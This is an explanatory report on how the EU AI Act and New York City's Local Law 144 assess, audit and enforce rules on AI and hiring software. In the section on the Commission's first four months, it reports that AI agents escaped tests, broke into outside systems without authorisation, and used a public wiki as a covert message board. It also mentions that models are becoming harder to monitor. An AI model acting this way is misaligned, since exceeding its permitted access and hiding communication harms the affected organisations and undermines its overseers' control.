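Stricter rules apply to serious incidents, which the Act defines as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical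 infrastructure or infringements that are widespread across the EU. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if necessary to meet the deadline.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The market surveillance authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

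The fundamental rights category of serious incidents probably includes age discrimination by hiring software, which breaks EU equality law. Suppose an employer compares the people its CV-ranking software rejected with those it accepted, and finds that the software marks down nearly everyone over 55. The employer would have to inform the provider and the authority immediately, the provider would have at most 15 days to report, and the authority would have to inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. This reporting depends on the employer making the comparison. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so an employer may never make the comparison if the instructions don't mention it.

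Deployers must also suspend use of the system, whether or not an incident has occurred, if they have reason to think that it may present a risk even when they follow the instructions. They must then inform the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor.

### What the authorities can order

Market surveillance authorities have more power than an outside auditor usually has. In the amended text compiled by Osborne Clarke, Article 74 gives them full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. They can also see the source code if they need it to judge conformity and other checks have not been enough.

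An authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it under Article 79. If it finds a breach, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline it sets, at most 15 working days away. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

One country's decision can then apply across the EU. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other member states must also take appropriate action. If any of them objects, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide whether the measure is justified.

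Article 80 covers providers that wrongly decide their system is exempt from the high-risk rules. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt the exemption can re-examine it, require the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements. This is the main remedy for the weakness in classification, though the database will give the authority less information now that providers no longer publish their reasons there.

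Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Exam-monitoring software might meet a harmonised standard for overall accuracy and yet repeatedly flag students with involuntary tics as cheating. After evaluating the system under Article 79 and consulting the bodies responsible for fundamental rights, the authority can require the provider or another responsible company to remove the risk. It must inform the other member states and the Commission, which then decides whether the measure was justified.

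This makes Article 82 a kind of adequacy assessment by a regulator. A company cannot defend a harmful system simply by showing that it followed the standard, which matters when committees of engineers write the standards. But the authority can use Article 82 only if it already had sufficient reason to suspect a risk, so the article won't help it find dangers that nobody has noticed.

For AI in products, the authorities follow the product law's own procedures instead of Articles 79 to 83 where those give equivalent protection.

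### Fines

The Act sets maximum fines, and national authorities or courts choose the amount in each case.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Lower limit for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Selling or using a prohibited kind of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies |
| Breaking the duties of providers, deployers, importers, distributors or notified bodies | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | Whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps |
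| Giving a notified body or authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher | Whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps |

Small mid-caps are companies that have recently outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized business. The Digital Omnibus added them to the last two rows. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that skipped its conformity assessment, this cut the maximum fine from €15 million under the 2024 text to €3 million.

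Notified bodies can be fined as well, so a certifier that failed to verify a system properly would risk fines in addition to claims for damages. Public authorities may face less risk of fines, because each member state decides how far to fine its own. Article 99's list of breaches also leaves out Article 82, so a company that ignores an order under that article to make a compliant system safer has broken none of the listed duties. Any penalty seems to depend on national law, though the authority could still restrict or withdraw the system.

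### Who would notice a fault

Under Annex VII, an outside examiner looks for faults even if nobody has complained. Under internal control, which covers nearly all the uses in Annex III, only the provider examines the system before sale. A provider that found a serious fault would normally repair it before signing the declaration. This leaves no outside finding to trigger the duties in Articles 20, 73 or 79. Those duties begin when the provider, a deployer or an authority notices a problem, and the provider has a financial reason not to notice.

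Several rules help people identify and report problems. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on most Annex III systems can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. EU whistleblower law protects staff who report infringements.

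National bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can also obtain a system's documentation. Since the 2026 amendment, they have to request it through the market surveillance authority instead of directly from the company. If the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were infringed, these bodies can ask for a technical test, which the authority must organise.

The power to ask for a test is probably the most useful of these, because it can produce evidence about a system that only the provider has assessed. An explanation given to one applicant covers a single decision, but an equality body with the documentation and a proper test could find a pattern across thousands. It would first need enough staff and a reason to pick this product from all those in the database.

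### Why the start moved

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026 and to AI in products from August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus moved the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028.

In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission asked for a delay because member states were late in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies, and companies had no harmonised standards, guidance or compliance tools for the high-risk requirements. The Commission argued that starting on time would raise costs and slow innovation. It estimated that the whole package, which also changed other parts of the Act, would save €297 million to €433 million. It did not do an impact assessment, saying the changes were technical.

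The Commission originally wanted the rules to start when standards or other support tools were available, with two dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council made those dates the fixed start. Companies can now plan around known dates, but the rules will apply then even if the standards are not ready. The final text merely states in its preamble that the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time".

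Article 111 exempts a system from the high-risk rules if it was put on the market before they start to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The Digital Omnibus clarified that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline is enough. A company could sell a single licence for its CV-ranking software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 whether or not they change.

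Few companies will want to leave their software unchanged for long, which limits the damage from the exemption. But it still gives providers a reason to hold back improvements, including safety improvements, that might count as a significant change in design.

### What else the amendment changed

The narrower definition of a safety component may matter less than it seems, because a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. A component now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Without the failure test, a provider could avoid the high-risk rules by describing the component's purpose carefully. Software that decides when lift doors close would still be a safety component, whatever the manufacturer calls it, but software that sends lifts to the busiest floors probably would not.

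The requirements for products could change again. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must identify cases where a sector law in Section A of Annex I already gives equal or better protection. It can then limit the AI Act's requirements for those products, including the rules on risk management, data and human oversight, as long as overall protection does not fall. A notified body preparing to assess toys or medical devices may not know exactly what it has to check until a year before the rules apply.

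The Commission must add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, monitoring and incident reporting. But Articles 79 and 82 and the AI Act's fines won't apply directly to a factory robot, so the authorities will have to rely on the powers and penalties in machinery law.

The Digital Omnibus also made the AI Office the regulator for the high-risk systems whose third-party assessments it manages. It can inspect premises, order corrective measures, impose fines and make a company's promises legally binding. It can add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company delays complying with an order. It must publish its decisions on breaches and binding promises, which will give outsiders more information than a provider's self-assessment does. If a notified body performs an assessment badly, the Commission can withdraw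 the task immediately.

The Commission's proposal would have ended the registration requirement for systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Lawmakers kept it, so authorities will at least have a list of the companies that claimed an exemption.

### Standards and assessors at the end of 2026

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation organisations, to deliver the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed the deadline. A draft standard on quality management went out for public comment only in October 2025. That month the two organisations agreed to shorten their procedures, hoping to finish the standards by the end of 2026. The Commission still has to assess each finished standard before providers can rely on it for a presumption of conformity.

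The supply of assessors is in a worse state. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in a statement on the deal between Parliament and the Council that designation can begin only once further implementing rules are in place at EU and national level, which might happen in early 2027. On that timetable, no bodies would be designated under the AI Act by the end of 2026. Team-NB complained that legislators had made little use of almost two years.

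Team-NB's members have an interest in a lighter procedure, but the timing supports their argument. Early 2027 to August 2028 is about 18 months, and most notified bodies in the Commission's survey said that certifying a medical device already takes more than 13. That leaves at most five months to designate a body before it starts an assessment. Team-NB also expects the missing standards to make each assessment more complex, because the assessor has to judge the manufacturer's own solutions.

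To speed up designation, lawmakers let a body submit a single application under the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for this. A body that already covers several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. The law is less clear about how long existing medical-device assessors can use their interim power to check the AI requirements. The preamble describes the power as lasting 18 months from July 27, 2026, which would end it in January 2028, six months before the product rules apply. The article sets January 28, 2028 only as the deadline for applying for designation and doesn't state that the power ends then. Unless the Commission clarifies this, manufacturers won't know whether a body with a pending application can assess their devices in the summer of 2028.

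Biometric systems have an earlier deadline and no existing assessors. If neither the standards nor the notified bodies are ready by December 2, 2027, companies will have no lawful way to put new face-identification systems on the private market. Police forces could still get them, because the market surveillance authority does the assessment for them. Companies that started selling before the deadline could continue without any assessment, so the shortage would protect their unassessed systems from new competitors.

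## The EU AI Act: outside evaluation of general-purpose models

Developers of the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude never have to go to a notified body, so the shortage of these bodies doesn't delay them. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. In the amended text compiled by Osborne Clarke, the definitions of conformity assessment and the CE mark cover only high-risk systems. A company can therefore release a general-purpose model in the EU without a certificate or a regulator's approval. A hiring tool built on that model is still a high-risk system, and its provider has to assess it.

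Developers of the most capable models instead have continuing duties under Article 55. A voluntary code describes how to fulfil them, including the role of outside evaluators.

### A threshold and four duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

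Under Article 55, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

None of these duties mentions an outsider. The Act's preamble allows testing to be either internal or independent.

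### When the Code requires an outside evaluator

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. Its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute hosts the chapter's full text as *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Under Appendix 3.5, both the company's staff and qualified independent external evaluators must test the model for these risks.

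An early draft listed the AI Office, alongside third-party evaluators, as a possible tester before release, The Decoder reported. The final appendix leaves out the AI Office, and the company finds the evaluators itself.

An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and if the company doesn't control its conclusions. The Code doesn't forbid the company from paying the evaluator or specify when fees become large enough to create dependence. The evaluator also needs expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and proper information security.

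One of the two exceptions lets a company skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This saves a developer from paying for new tests of a smaller, cheaper version of something it already sells. But the company makes the comparison itself, and the reference model may never have had an outside evaluation.

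The other exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company can go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk and justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office.

### What evaluators can see

The company must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing resources. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safety measures. Testing that version shows what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their test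 inputs and outputs, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the test.

Much depends on the words "adequate" and "appropriate", which the company interprets first. It can also weigh the security risk of giving outsiders access. However, it must describe to the AI Office what access it gave, so there should at least be a record if an evaluator saw very little.

The Code also requires outside access after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the least protected version of it, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

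### The developer decides

The outside evaluator cannot stop a release. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as levels of capability, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the model meets them. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Suppose an outside laboratory finds that a new model can guide a biology graduate through most of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. The developer might conclude that its filters block such requests, judge the remaining risk acceptable and release the model that week. It would have to send the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons for releasing the model, any available reports from the evaluators, and an explanation of whether and how their input affected the decision.

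The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The public may therefore be using the model before the Office has the test results.

The Code also requires the company to review, at least once a year, whether its safety framework is adequate and whether the company is following it. But the company can do the whole review itself, and the Code calls for external assurance only "as appropriate". This gives outsiders a much weaker role in examining the company than in testing the model.

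### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission lists Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. Anthropic has also signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories that August.

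Companies have the same duties under Article 55 whether or not they sign the Code of Practice, but signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply until a harmonised standard exists. Other companies must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

The AI Act and the Code of Practice differ most on outside evaluation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). However, the explicit requirement is in the Code. A company like Meta could argue that thorough internal testing satisfies Article 55 of the Act. The Commission could reply that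 state-of-the-art evaluation now includes outside testers, and that argument will become stronger if most of the industry uses them. No court has settled the question.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself, through the AI Office. It usually begins by demanding documents and information under Article 91. If these aren't enough to judge whether a company complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office.

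For an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission can require access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing, in which case the Commission, rather than the developer, chooses the outside evaluator. An implementing regulation that entered into force on August 10, 2026 sets the procedures for giving access and selecting experts. The Future of Life Institute hosts it under the title *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

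Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The two sides normally hold a "structured dialogue" first (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The provider can offer commitments during these talks, and the Commission can then make them binding.

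Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds are breaching the Act, ignoring a measure under Article 93, giving misleading answers to a request for information, and refusing access to a model. Breaking the Code is not itself a ground for a fine, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

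### The first four months

The Commission gained these powers on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. The other covered security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations, and went to developers the Commission has not named.

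The Commission soon turned to AI agents that had escaped from tests. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Claude had entered three organisations' systems without authorisation. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Claude had real internet access because of a setup mistake at Irregular, Anthropic's outside testing partner. Outside evaluation can also create risks, particularly when the evaluator is testing how well a model can hack.

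On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission acknowledged an incident report from OpenAI two days later but wouldn't say when it had arrived, according to Cornelißen. The date matters because the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while Article 55 only prohibits "undue delay". On September 11, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said publicly that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

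According to Euronews, as cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On November 6 the Office sent further questions about how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

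The replies arrived on November 24. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. The Commission had therefore not yet used Articles 92, 93 or 101 in these two cases.

By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU took months to get access to Mythos for testing after US export control orders, and that an unnamed EU official admitted this could happen again.

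### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defence under Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act any research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Several lawyers argue that this covers both companies' incidents. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but begin to apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, Punto Informatico reports.

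The Commission can find some support for this in the text. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, and the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". But that phrase fits a planned trial with real users better than agents accidentally escaping a closed test. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, have warned that the current rules don't cover the testing phase and leave Europeans unprotected. If formal proceedings open, this may be the first question the companies take to court.

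The Code requires companies to carry out the full risk assessment, including external evaluation, at least before they put a model on the market. During development, it allows lighter tests that don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3, so a company can run powerful agents internally for months before an outsider has to evaluate them. Even a ruling in the Commission's favour would not by itself require companies to bring in external evaluators earlier.

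### Flexibility and its price

The lighter procedure is sensible because methods for testing models change within months, and a technical standard that took three years to write would probably be out of date on publication. A four-year certificate, like those for biometric systems, would mean little for a model that its developer keeps updating. The Code instead requires whatever methods are state of the art at the time, and an updated Model Report at least every six months for a company's most capable models unless nothing relevant has changed.

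Requiring a certificate from a notified body would also have run into the shortage of assessors that affects the high-risk rules. Under the Code, developers can use the few specialists available now, and the AI Office sees the results.

However, the company has a lot of influence over those results. It picks the evaluator, limits the evaluator's access, and writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk. The evaluator may hope to be hired again, and a developer that has spent heavily on training has a reason to interpret ambiguous findings in its own favour. Uuk reports that in November, The Future Society and two other organisations wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about computing use and evaluation results.

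The AI Office is the obvious body to do that, but it has only around 125 employees, according to The New Indian Express. In July 2025, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter called for 200 people to implement the Act, 100 of them in the AI safety unit. They had written the chapter assuming it would cover 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or concentrates on the most capable models, a small staff will have to read a growing number of reports.

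A partial remedy is possible under existing law. Article 92 lets the Commission investigate systemic risks without first finding a breach, and appoint experts to do the testing. The Commission could use these experts, at its own expense, to evaluate each leading developer's most capable model about once a year, and compare their findings with the company's Model Report. Companies would still decide whether to release their models, but they would know that experts they hadn't hired might soon repeat the tests.

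## New York City: bias audits of hiring software

New York City makes employers mainly responsible for having hiring software assessed, whereas the EU AI Act gives that responsibility to the software's developer. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use software to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers from Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute.

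### Which tools count

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies only on the tool's score or ranking, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, for example by a recruiter.

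The law covers early screening, so an employer can't avoid it just by leaving the final choice to a manager. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP's guidance for employers, excludes software that searches a CV database for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied. The law applies only if the job is at a New York City office at least part of the time, or is a remote job attached to one.

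The weight test makes the law easy to avoid. Suppose two employers buy the same CV-ranking software. One gives the ranking 40% of the weight, and a recruiter's rating and years of experience 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the recruiter's rating 40% and the ranking 30%, so it doesn't need one, although the ranking may still decide the outcome for many applicants. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. In the EU, software that ranks applicants is high-risk whatever weight an employer gives it.

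### The audit, the notice and the fines

DCWP does not license or approve auditors. Its guidance rules out anyone who works for the employer or the software vendor, has helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. A vendor may commission an independent audit of its product and share the audit with customers, but each employer remains responsible for having a valid audit.

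The employer must publish the date of the audit, where the data came from, the results for each group, the number of people whose race or sex was unknown, and the date it began using the tool. It can post this information in the careers section of its website or link to it from there. The employer does not have to publish the full audit, and the city keeps no public collection of the summaries.

Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. The notice can be a general statement on the careers page, but it must name the qualifications or characteristics that the tool assesses and explain how to request an accommodation. Employers don't have to offer human review unless another law, such as disability law, requires it, so an applicant who distrusts the software may have to apply elsewhere.

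The law, as published on intro.nyc, sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* calculates that one violation a day at the top rate would cost $547,500 a year.

### The selection rate and the impact ratio

The auditor must calculate how often the tool favours each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that it accepts. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

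If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 120 of 1,000 from another, the selection rates are 20% and 12%. The first group's impact ratio is 1 and the second group's is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, so members of the second group are 60% as likely to be selected.

Combinations of sex and race matter because opposite disparities can cancel out. For example, equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women might apply, and the tool might select 20% of the white women and Black men but only 12% of the white men and Black women. Men and women would then have the same overall rate, 16%, and so would Black and white applicants. The ratios for sex and for race would all be 1, but when the four groups are compared separately, white men and Black women would have a ratio of 0.6.

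Some tools score people instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can miss a disparity among the top scorers. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups could have equal scoring rates while one gets nearly all the interviews.

The usual benchmark for these ratios is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines on employee selection. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The second group in the first example would have needed at least 160 selections instead of 120. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls this a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't determine whether an employer broke the law. National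 Law Review's *AI Employment Law* explains that if a tool has a disparate impact, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A typing test with a ratio of 0.6 might be lawful for hiring typists but not for hiring drivers.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6, or even 0.1, can publish the figure and go on using the tool. DCWP confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". City, state and federal discrimination laws still apply, but DCWP doesn't enforce them for these tools and refers discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission.

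In ISO/IEC's terms, a New York bias audit is closer to an evaluation than to an audit, because the auditor reports a disparity and the law doesn't require anyone to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

The law's designers expected publicity to lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers to buy fairer ones. This works only if applicants can find the audits. *Null Compliance* tested whether they could in the autumn of 2023, using 155 trained students who searched for audits and notices as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, without submitting applications. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to correct mistakes.

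Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for a report, and many of the documents they identified as reports were something else, such as diversity statements. None of the reports explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

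The study's title refers to the difficulty of knowing why the researchers found no audit reports for the other 373 employers. Some may use no automated tools, or may have put the report where nobody could find it. Others may have decided that their tools fall outside the law's definition, or may be breaking the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so the study couldn't count the employers that failed to comply. When the researchers asked employers directly, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses.

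In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer and collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. Not all of that software ranks people, but the gap is hard to explain unless many employers have decided that the law doesn't cover them.

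### What the published figures hide

In the reports from the first study, nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of the audits they collected. The results differ partly because the first figure is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits, each of which can contain dozens of ratios. The second sample was also larger and later.

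Missing data makes both figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know some applicants' race or sex, and DCWP doesn't allow auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be on the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

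An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading ratios based on a handful of people, but in the first study it removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The required calculations also don't cover age or disability.

Employers may pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a reader often can't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that published it. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data. DCWP set no requirements for test data because it wanted to leave room for better methods. Some auditors used random numbers as the scores of imaginary applicants. Random scores will tend to show little difference between groups, however biased the real tool is.

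Better rules on data would solve only part of the problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city also left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer often can't help, because it rents the software and has no access to the vendor's model or training data. An auditor can calculate the required ratios from a table of applicants and outcomes, but those ratios may show only that a tool disadvantages a group, not why.

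### Why a bad audit may stay unpublished

Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 meets the city's requirement, but it also gives rejected applicants and their lawyers evidence for a discrimination claim, so the employer has a reason not to publish it. No federal body has promised that audits published to comply with a local law won't count against the employer. Even a ratio above 0.8 can help an opponent in court, since it doesn't prove that the employer didn't discriminate.

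*Null Compliance* cites a companion study in which auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Some auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. At least one employer took down a report with ratios below that 0.8 threshold, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. If employers tend to withhold or remove unflattering reports, the published ones make hiring software look fairer than it is.

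The researchers suggest that lawyers may consider a city fine the smaller risk. This has more to do with the likelihood of a penalty than its size. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. That is less than a year of maximum city fines, but an employer that expects no fine will still prefer to stay silent.

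The federal part of the risk may have shrunk, since the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in 2025 (Legal 500, *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI*, 2026). Private lawsuits are still a risk for employers, and now for vendors too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 150 jobs through Workday's website alleged that its AI discriminated against older applicants. In 2024 a federal court let him sue Workday as an agent of the employers, and in 2025 it conditionally allowed others to join the age claim.

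Employers objected to the law from the start. In late 2021, Freedberg, Ray and Paretti, lawyers at a firm that represents employers, Littler, predicted in *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools* that it would make many automated hiring tools difficult or even infeasible to use. Some companies stopped using the tools in the city, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because nobody has to measure the bias of the recruiters who replaced the software.

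Employers have a fair complaint about liability, because the law requires them to publish possible evidence against themselves but doesn't set a passing result. Legal protection for honest audits would make publishing less risky, but it would have to cover only the act of publishing. If it also covered the discrimination, an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.6 every year and face less legal risk than before.

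### The Comptroller's audit of the city

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, published an audit in December 2025 that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The auditors interviewed officials, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and repeated some of DCWP's checks.

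Three quarters of the test calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. This is a serious fault in a system that relied on complaints. Applicants already had trouble complaining because DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool, which a person who received no notice is unlikely to know.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the publication of results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

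The 32 companies came from Cornell researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers that had published audits, so the 17 potential violations were at companies that had at least tried to comply. Neither review could show how many employers were using an unaudited tool.

Six months earlier, the previous commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had defended the agency's approach in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025). She told the City Council that DCWP put education first because it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and had not received many complaints. The lack of resources is a reasonable excuse for doing few investigations, but the lack of complaints is a weaker one, given what happened to the test calls.

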